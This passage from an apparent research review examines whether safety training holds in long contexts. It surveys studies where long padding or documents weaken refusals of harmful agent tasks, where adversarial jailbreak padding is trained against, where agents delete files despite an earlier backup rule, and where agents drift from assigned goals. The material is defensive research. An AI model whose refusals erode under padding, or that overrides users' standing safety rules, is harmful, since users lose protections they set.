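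Training on long comparisons did more. Tang and colleagues trained four judges this way, and the average rate at which they chose the safer of two answers in long contexts rose from 39% to 60%. Long safety examples would help less in preference training if a judge this unreliable graded the answers.

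## How long do safety examples need to be?

A safety example needs to be long enough to contain everything the safe response depends on. A plainly harmful request may need only a little surrounding text, but harm that builds up over an agent's work could take 10,000 tokens or more to show. For a fixed number of training tokens, theory predicts that it is better to lengthen examples until they contain roughly everything the response depends on, then to add more examples. Experiments on exact tasks suggest that a small share of long examples among many short ones can be enough, though nobody appears to have tested this on refusals.

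### Length and number are separate requirements

The bound behind the fourth prediction comes from *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (October 2026). Its proof compares a trained model with a correct one, using a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and records whether the two models have disagreed, or still could. The machine can never return to a state it has left, so it changes state at most *C* times, however long the string is.

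If the two models agree on every string of up to *C* symbols, they also agree on every longer string. Strings shorter than *C* symbols may not reveal a wrong model, however many are used.

The number requirement is the usual one in statistics. To keep the error on new strings from the training range below *ε*, it is enough to train on

*N* ≥ (*B* log|*F*| + 3 log(2/*δ*)) / *ε*

random strings. Here |*F*| is how many different values a number inside the network can take, *δ* is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and *B* grows with the size of the models. Halving the tolerated error doubles the number of strings. The guarantee assumes a learner that tries random parameter settings until one fits every training example. For such a learner, a simple rule needs fewer examples than the size of the trained model would suggest, because *B* depends partly on how small a network could represent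 the rule.

### Spending a fixed number of tokens

Suppose an agent should stop at the third harmful step, each step counts as one symbol, and one in ten steps in its training runs is harmful. A run then demonstrates the rule only if it contains at least three harmful steps. The table shows a budget of 100,000 steps divided into runs of different lengths.

| Steps per run | Number of runs | Share with three harmful steps | Runs that demonstrate the rule |
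|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33,333 | 0.1% | 33 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7% | 702 |
| 30 | 3,333 | 59% | 1,962 |
| 35 | 2,857 | 69% | 1,982 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 998 |
| 1,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 100 |

The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the last column, so runs of 30 steps give a bound about 59 times lower than runs of 3 steps for the same budget. Runs of 1,000 steps waste most of the budget because nearly all of each run comes after the third harmful step. The paper proves that using strings in which the average number of informative symbols equals *C* always gives a bound within a factor of two of the best one for the budget. Here that rule gives 30 steps, whose bound is within about 1% of the best.

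The agent rollouts in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* averaged about 620 tokens per turn, so 30 steps of one turn each would take about 18,500 tokens. The longest WildJailbreak prompt is about as long as one of those turns.

The example is also optimistic. In the proof, *C* has to cover every wrong rule the trained model might have learned, so it would be larger than three. If only one step in a hundred were harmful, the length rule would give 300 steps. A developer could shorten the examples by packing the harmful steps closer together. But the bound assumes that training and test strings come from the same source, and in the flip-flop experiments a change in density alone caused errors.

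### Tests at five times the training length

The paper tests the tradeoff with small transformers on three tasks. In the first, the model reads a string of *a*'s and *b*'s and reports whether the string has formed at least six alternating blocks. In the second, it reports whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. In the third, it lists every letter that has followed the current one earlier in the string. The test strings are five times as long as the training strings, and a string counts as correct only if the model is right at every graded position.

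For a given token budget, the most accurate models had usually trained on longer strings rather than on many more strings, as had the models that reached 75% accuracy with the fewest tokens. Longer strings still helped in a control that held the total number of tokens constant, so the gain did not come only from their having more graded positions.

More complex rules needed longer training strings. One reason is that the amount of text needed for a pattern to appear in full grows faster than the pattern itself. A random string of 37 symbols has about an 80% chance of containing every letter of a 10-letter alphabet, but for a 20-letter alphabet the string must be 89 symbols long to have the same chance. Model size mattered less, and its effect had no consistent direction.

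The researchers kept only training runs with perfect accuracy on the training strings, so some results may rest on one run out of ten. They also say the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic numbers for particular models. An extension of the main theorem adds attention heads that see only nearby tokens. In that case, the training length that guarantees generalization grows exponentially with how far back those heads can see.

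In the closest safety result, most models trained on the *LongSafety* examples kept their gains when the input limit rose above the training length cutoff.

### The square-root result

Harmful requests sometimes come with extra text that disrupts a model's refusal. In defensive training, developers show the model such requests together with safe answers. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) concludes that to resist extra text of length *M*, a model needs training only on extra text of a length proportional to the square root of *M*.

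Their theorem concerns a one-layer linear transformer, whose attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that add up to one. The model sees *N* example pairs generated by an unknown linear rule and predicts the value for a new input. An opponent adds *M* further pairs and can shift their inputs, up to a limit, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If *d* is the number of entries in each input, the error after defensive training is at most of the order of

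*d* + *d*²/*N* + *N*² × (√*M*_test / *M*_train)⁴.

The attacker's effect on the prediction grows in proportion to *M*_test. In the bound, adversarial training shrinks the model's weights by a factor that grows with *M*_train². Squaring the error therefore gives a term that scales as *M*_test²/*M*_train⁴, which stays constant if *M*_train grows in proportion to the square root of *M*_test.

For a training length of 20 and a test length of 120, the ratio is √120/20, or about 0.55, and its fourth power is 0.09. Training at the full 120 would reduce the fourth power to about 0.00007, which is 1,296 times smaller. So even in the theorem, short training is much weaker than full-length training. The theorem guarantees only that the gap in length doesn't make the error grow without limit.

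The factor *N*² is a more serious restriction, because the square-root rule holds only if the rest of the prompt stays the same length. If the prompt grows too, *M*_train must grow with √(*N* × *M*_test) to keep the term constant. If the prompt and the test disturbance were both 100 times as long, the training disturbance would also have to be 100 times as long, not 10 times.

Fu and colleagues then trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using disturbances of 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them on 100 harmful requests with disturbances of 5 to 120 tokens. Training at 20 tokens cut the rate of harmful compliance by at least 30% in every experiment, including those that tested 120 tokens. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. Training at 50 tokens took about 18 to 20 hours per model, compared with 12 to 14 hours at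 20.

The ratio √*M*_test/*M*_train predicted compliance well when the test used the same type of disturbance as the training, with correlations above 0.7 in all five models. For two other types of test disturbance, the correlation was significant only in some models. For another two, training had already cut compliance to nearly zero in most cases, so there was little variation to correlate with the ratio.

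Training at longer lengths didn't always help. On one kind of prompt that doesn't rely on an added string, training at 20 tokens reduced the Vicuna model's compliance from 84% to 42%, but training at 50 tokens reduced it only to 55%. For these prompts, the variety of the training examples may matter more than their length.

The rule is poorly supported for long contexts. It implies that keeping the ratio at 0.55 for 100,000 tokens would take a training length of only about 580 tokens, which some existing safety examples already reach, but the experiments stop at 120 tokens. The theorem also assumes that the disturbance is at most proportional in length to the rest of the prompt, whereas 100,000 tokens around a 20-token request would be far longer than the request. And most text in an ordinary long context is harmless filler that dilutes the request, an effect that linear attention without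 a softmax models poorly.

### A few long examples among many short ones

Mixing in a few long examples takes less work than making every example long. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 examples of multiplying numbers of up to 5 digits by 3-digit numbers. These models failed completely on 7-digit numbers. When 50 of the 5,000 examples used 35-digit numbers instead, accuracy reached nearly 100% at both 5 and 35 digits. With fewer than 25 such examples, the models did not generalize.

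The timing of the long examples also mattered. A model that trained first on short examples and then on long ones needed about 1,000 of the long ones, and it forgot how to multiply 5-digit numbers. Developers who add a separate round of long safety training at the end could run into similar problems.

The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the size of the training set, from 30 in 1,000 to 70 in 10,000 and 100 in 100,000. But the models learned only the lengths in the mixture. Training with 35-digit examples did not teach them to handle 20 digits, and adding only even lengths taught them only even lengths. With 500 long examples spread over every length from 6 to 35 digits, accuracy was above 95% at each length.

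In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model. They used programs to generate step-by-step solutions to 18 algorithmic tasks. Each step was as small as possible and began by restating the values it needed, so that the model didn't have to find distant values and calculate with them at the same time. When adding large numbers, a model trained only on short examples scored 97% on short problems and 86.5% on the longest. With an older method that labels each digit's place, the scores were 57% and 24%.

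On tasks where short examples weren't enough, the researchers replaced some of them with medium and long ones while keeping the total constant. In almost all of these tasks, accuracy on long problems stopped improving much once the mix reached 80% short, 10% medium and 10% long examples.

In both studies, the mixtures contained examples from the longest test range, so neither result shows that a few long examples extend a skill beyond their own length. Hua and colleagues also found that training on one task did not significantly improve others that use the same type of algorithm. If safety training behaves the same way, long examples about one kind of harm may do little for another. Hua and colleagues limit their method to problems that an algorithm can solve, which excludes most judgments about harm.

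A small share of long examples can account for a large share of a training set's tokens. Ten thousand prompts at the WildJailbreak average of 142 tokens come to 1.4 million tokens. Adding ten examples of 100,000 tokens each increases the number of examples by only 0.1% but adds another million tokens.

### Substitutes for long safety text

Training on short safety examples with skipped position numbers, as in the SkipAlign method of Wu and colleagues, would take even less compute. No published work appears to have tested this method on refusals.

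Skipping positions may do little for models that have already trained on long documents, since they have already been trained on distant positions. It also adds no text, so it does not train the model to handle dilution. A more promising short example might put the harmful request inside about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, as in the hidden-code experiments.

Another substitute is to have the model write its own long training data. *LongPO* has the model answer the same instruction twice, once from a whole document and once from only the relevant passage, and trains it to prefer the second answer. This method extended two 7-billion-parameter models to 512,000 tokens. *SoLoPO* (2025) splits long-context preference training into ordinary training on short contexts and a second part that aligns the rewards for long inputs with those for short ones.

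The same approach could work for refusals. If a model refuses a request that appears alone, its refusal could be the training target for the same request inside a long document. The approach would not help with harm that is apparent only from the full text, because the short version would leave out the evidence.

### What developers report

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on short data alone significantly reduced the long-context ability gained in pretraining. A mix with 0.1% long examples gave the best balance between short and long benchmarks. Preference training on short examples alone then did not harm long-context performance, as long as the fine-tuned model was already good at long tasks. These findings are about capability. For safety, Meta also trained on examples of safe behavior after demonstrations of unsafe behavior in the context. Short question-and-answer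 sets don't contain such examples.

The best share of long examples may differ between models, since a 1% share of synthetic long examples slightly lowered ProLong's scores on long tasks. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on examples of at most 4,000 tokens improved results within a 128,000-token context, but still concludes that developers need good long instruction data.

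More recently, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long agent rollouts. After OpenAI trained a model to remember them, the model stayed aligned through longer rollouts. This fits the third prediction, that practicing a related skill carries some safety over to long inputs. But this was one of several fixes, and others may have contributed to the improvement. OpenAI also recommends that evaluations match the length of runs in real use.

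## Do refusals and standing instructions hold as real contexts grow?

As the context grows, some models refuse more often and others less often. The fifth prediction implies this variation for behavior that short examples don't determine. Models are less reliable at following safety rules that a user or developer states during the work. Current models sometimes break such a rule after only 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, and in similar tests they could usually still recite the rule after breaking it. In several experiments, the content of the added text mattered more than its length.

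### Harmful agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools and asks it to do harmful tasks, such as posting disinformation, as well as harmless counterparts. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. They used the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions, so that failures would probably come from the padding.

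The table shows what happened as they added random tokens after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | rose from about 5% to about 40% | fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell from about 80% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell slightly, then jumped near its 128,000-token limit | fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

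The researchers report a refusal rate of about 10% for Grok at 200,000 tokens in their abstract, but about 40%, half the original rate, in their results. Either would be a large fall.

It is unclear whether GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals make it safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some refusals in long contexts. A model might, for example, refuse because it has lost track of the task. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its scores kept falling.

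The harm score, which measures how much of a harmful job the agent completes, can also mislead. Roughly,

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × share of the work completed on attempted tasks.

For GPT-4.1-nano, the share of harmful tasks it attempted fell from 95% to 60%, and its score on harmless tasks, a rough measure of ability, fell from 80% to 40%. Multiplying the two ratios, (0.60/0.95) × (0.40/0.80), gives an expected harm score of about 32% of its original value, close to the threefold fall the researchers measured. Lost ability therefore accounts for more of the fall than refusals do.

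A model's harm score can fall even as it refuses less. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful tasks and completes 90% of the work on the rest, which gives a harm score of 0.18. If in a long context it refuses only 40% but completes 5% of the work, the score drops to 0.03, although the model attempts three times as many harmful tasks. Grok's refusals and harm scores both fell in this way, so its score at 200,000 tokens reflects incompetence more than caution. A newer model that lost its refusals the same way but kept its ability at that length would do real damage.

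Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the work. A small share of refusals came after the agent had called a tool, and this share grew with context length, especially in Grok. An agent that refuses late may already have gathered the information it needed to do harm.

The study's weaknesses affect its refusal figures most. The researchers accessed the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters, and Grok also refused some harmless tasks. Random tokens are also very different from the logs and code that fill a real agent's context.

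### Harmful requests about real documents

Lu and colleagues' *LongSafety* benchmark uses more natural text. Crowd workers collected web documents on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and politics, and for each one wrote a request that might draw an unsafe answer. The model answers twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, and a case counts as safe only if both answers are safe.

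Of the 16 models, only the two Claude 3.5 models gave safe answers in more than 55% of the 1,543 cases. For six of the models, the table compares these results with their results on the request alone.

| Model | Safe, request alone | Safe, with document | Expected if the document had no effect and the two answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
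| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The last column is the square of the first because a model must now give two safe answers to the same request. Those answers usually agree, so the true baseline lies between the first and last columns. Requiring two safe answers could still explain much of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but not the collapse of the two small models. Llama 3.1 8B ranked second of eight open models on requests alone and seventh with documents. As with the parity models and the safety classifiers, results on short inputs didn't predict which model would do well on long ones.

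Two smaller experiments separate the effect of content from that of length. In the first, the researchers paired 400 requests with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document. Results with random words were similar to those with unrelated documents. Content mattered much more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than for the Llama 3.1 models, whose safety rates differed little among the three kinds of text.

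The length experiment used 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. The researchers cut each document into 100-word paragraphs, ranked them by relevance to the harmful subject, and built contexts of different lengths from the most relevant ones. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply between no context and 500 words, then barely changed.

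For the GPT-4o models, a few relevant paragraphs caused nearly all of the decline. The change of task may explain this more than length does, since the request becomes ordinary work on a document. Llama's decline is better evidence of a length effect, because each longer context added paragraphs that were less relevant than the earlier ones. But these models date from 2024, and the longest contexts were short by current standards.

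### A safety rule from many messages ago

Refusing a harmful request depends on a disposition trained into the model's weights. A rule such as "ask me before you delete anything" exists only in the context, and the model has to find it there each time the rule applies.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an everyday version of this problem in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one case, a user asks an agent to back up a file before deleting it, chats about the literature of Kyoto and Bauhaus buildings, then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. The agent should still make the backup. The test has 103 such cases across six areas, including email, finance and files. The chat in between has about 6,000 tokens in 56 to 160 messages and contains nothing meant to mislead the agent.

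Each case has four versions, with a short or long history and a final request that either repeats the rule or leaves it in the history. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule. The last column, the GHOST rate, counts only runs in which the agent broke the rule after the long history but finished the matching run safely when the request repeated the rule.

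| Model | Short, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated | GHOST rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 | 27.8 |
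| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 8.5 |

For GPT-5.5, neither a long history nor an unrepeated rule caused problems alone, but together they raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 12.4%. The wording of the final request can't explain the increase, because the same wording worked after a short history.

These failures happened well within the models' context windows. Shen and colleagues tested only one long length, so their results don't show how the rate changes beyond 6,000 tokens. The chat also changes the subject, unlike a longer conversation about the same files.

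This rule should be easy by the standard of short programs, because it appears once and nothing later revokes it. The results suggest that an agent can fail to follow an easy rule because it never looks for the rule. "Delete the file" reads like a complete request, and nothing in it refers back to the backup.

Repeating the rule at the right moment mostly fixes the problem. Qwen3.5-4B's GHOST rate fell from 27.8% to 3.7% when a second model saved each safety rule as the user stated it and added the relevant ones to the later request. A general reminder lowered the rate only to 23.3%. When the researchers also checked every action against the saved rules before it ran, GPT-5.5 had no failures in 515 matched pairs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

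### Small risks over many opportunities

Small risks add up over these opportunities as they do over the steps of a rollout, and Shen and colleagues show that this holds even if the opportunities aren't independent. Let *ε* be a floor on the chance that an agent breaks a rule at each opportunity, given that it has kept the rule so far. The chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is then at least

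1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

The table uses GPT-5.5's rates after a long history as values of *ε*.

| Opportunities | Rule repeated each time (*ε* = 1.0%) | Rule only in the history (*ε* = 12.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 12% |
| 5 | 5% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 73% |
| 20 | 18% | 93% |

These figures are illustrations because the measured rates are averages over different tasks, not minimum failure rates for every task. If GPT-5.5 always failed on the same 12.4% of tasks and never on the others, a user who repeated one task 20 times would still face a 12.4% chance of seeing a failure. The table applies to a user who brings a new task each time.

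A violation eventually becomes certain if the floor stays the same forever, or if it falls but the floors still add up to infinity. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of no violation after *n* opportunities is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks to zero. If the risk halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the total is finite and the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. An agent might be in this position if it learned from each near miss, or if its software repeated the rule often enough.

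The bound depends on the number of opportunities, not tokens, so an agent with a short context can still accumulate risk over a long task. Chen, Wang and Qu point out in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, that the software around a model can keep the context short by summarizing or discarding the history between steps. Summarizing adds another risk, because any rule left out of the summary is lost.

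### Rules that a model can recite but doesn't follow

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, found that forgetting accounts for few of the cases in which a model breaks a rule. Their conversations begin with a rule, such as always answering in exactly three bullet points, and continue with related questions that never mention it. At several points they copied the conversation into two branches, asking the next question in one and asking the model to state the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule it had failed to apply in the other branch.

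One of the seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a large share of the failures, but without it the figure was still 84.4%. Length had little effect over the range in the main test. The models satisfied both the rule and the question 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Conditional rules, which apply only in some circumstances, were the hardest at 88.6%, and remembered facts were the easiest at 93.7%. That ranking fits the first prediction, but the gap is small and each model had only 25 tests per category.

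*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of simulated conversations with instructions taken from real conversations, found that models followed instructions less reliably as conversations grew longer, even when they had only one instruction to follow. The decline was much larger when the user introduced several instructions one after another and the model had to follow them all.

Whether a rule requires or forbids something may also affect how well it holds. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave agents eight formatting rules in a policy file and then had them debug a web application for up to 25 turns. Some rules required things, such as an incident number in every reply, and others forbade things, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but its compliance with the bullet point ban fell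 from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Prohibitions failed more often than requirements in three of the four models with results for each rule. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke almost no rules.

Gamage attributes the failures to dilution, but dilution alone doesn't explain the difference, since both kinds of rule came from the same file. Perhaps each reply with the incident number adds a fresh example of the rule to the context, while a reply without bullet points leaves no visible reminder that they are forbidden. The study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, that would be bad news for safety, because most safety rules are prohibitions.

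Length again did not explain all of the failures. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, made two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, break more rules. When Gamage replaced these with neutral tool descriptions of similar length, most or all of the extra failures disappeared. Gamage chose formatting rules because a simple program can check them. It remains untested whether bans on deleting files or sharing passwords weaken at the same rate.

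OpenAI reports that its model stayed aligned through longer rollouts after it was trained to remember instructions. The company gives no rates or lengths, and its description doesn't distinguish recalling an instruction from following it. If most failures resemble those in Zhu and Yuan's tests, training a model only to repeat its instructions would help little.

### Drift in character and goals

Long conversations can also change how a model presents itself, which researchers call persona drift. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, with up to 2,484 user messages each. They copied the context at various points, asked the copy a question such as which programming language it likes best, and compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh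 chat but name Python after real coding work.

In the main comparison, which used one session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 3-point scale measuring how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. The drift was already present at the first measurement in each session and declined slightly afterward, so it did not build up with length. Real text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the session itself. Coding tools automatically summarize the history when the context fills up, but these summaries didn't reliably remove the drift.

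The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge, a Claude model, found an average shift of 0.165 points, but other judges disagreed even about its direction, and the consensus of five judges was a shift of about 1% of the scale. Naming a favorite language is also not a safety failure. The clearest practical problem was that some models, mainly older Claude models, stopped following a request to output a single command with no explanation.

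In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of three open models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed in character during coding and writing help but drifted when users discussed emotional troubles or questioned them about their own nature. The further a model had drifted, the more harmful its answer to a harmful question on the next turn tended to be, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

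The latest user message predicted the model's position along this direction well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. It was a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A 15-turn conversation is too short to rule out slower effects, but here the subject of the conversation predicted drift better than its length did.

Agents keep to their goals in a similar way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximize profit, while messages during the simulation pressed them to favor companies with low emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1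 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept chasing profit. Sonnet switched goals when it used extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models always switched. This is close to the rule of obeying the latest instruction, but the new goal replaced the old one at the start of the context, so the model had to follow it despite 15 steps of its own contrary behavior. The contents of the history again explain more than its length, since the same models were steady over 30 steps when the history contained no drift.

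Drift from a standing instruction can also make a model refuse more unsafe requests. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play characters such as a vampire or the computer HAL 9000 through more than 100 rounds of conversation, up to about 110,000 tokens. At first, playing a character made the models more willing to answer unsafe requests. As the conversation went on, the models drifted out of character, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks, and their refusal rate for unsafe requests rose toward its level without a character.

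In these conversations, the effect of the instruction in the context weakened while the trained tendency to refuse returned. However, the unsafe requests were short and plain, and each came at the end of the conversation, where a model is least likely to overlook it.
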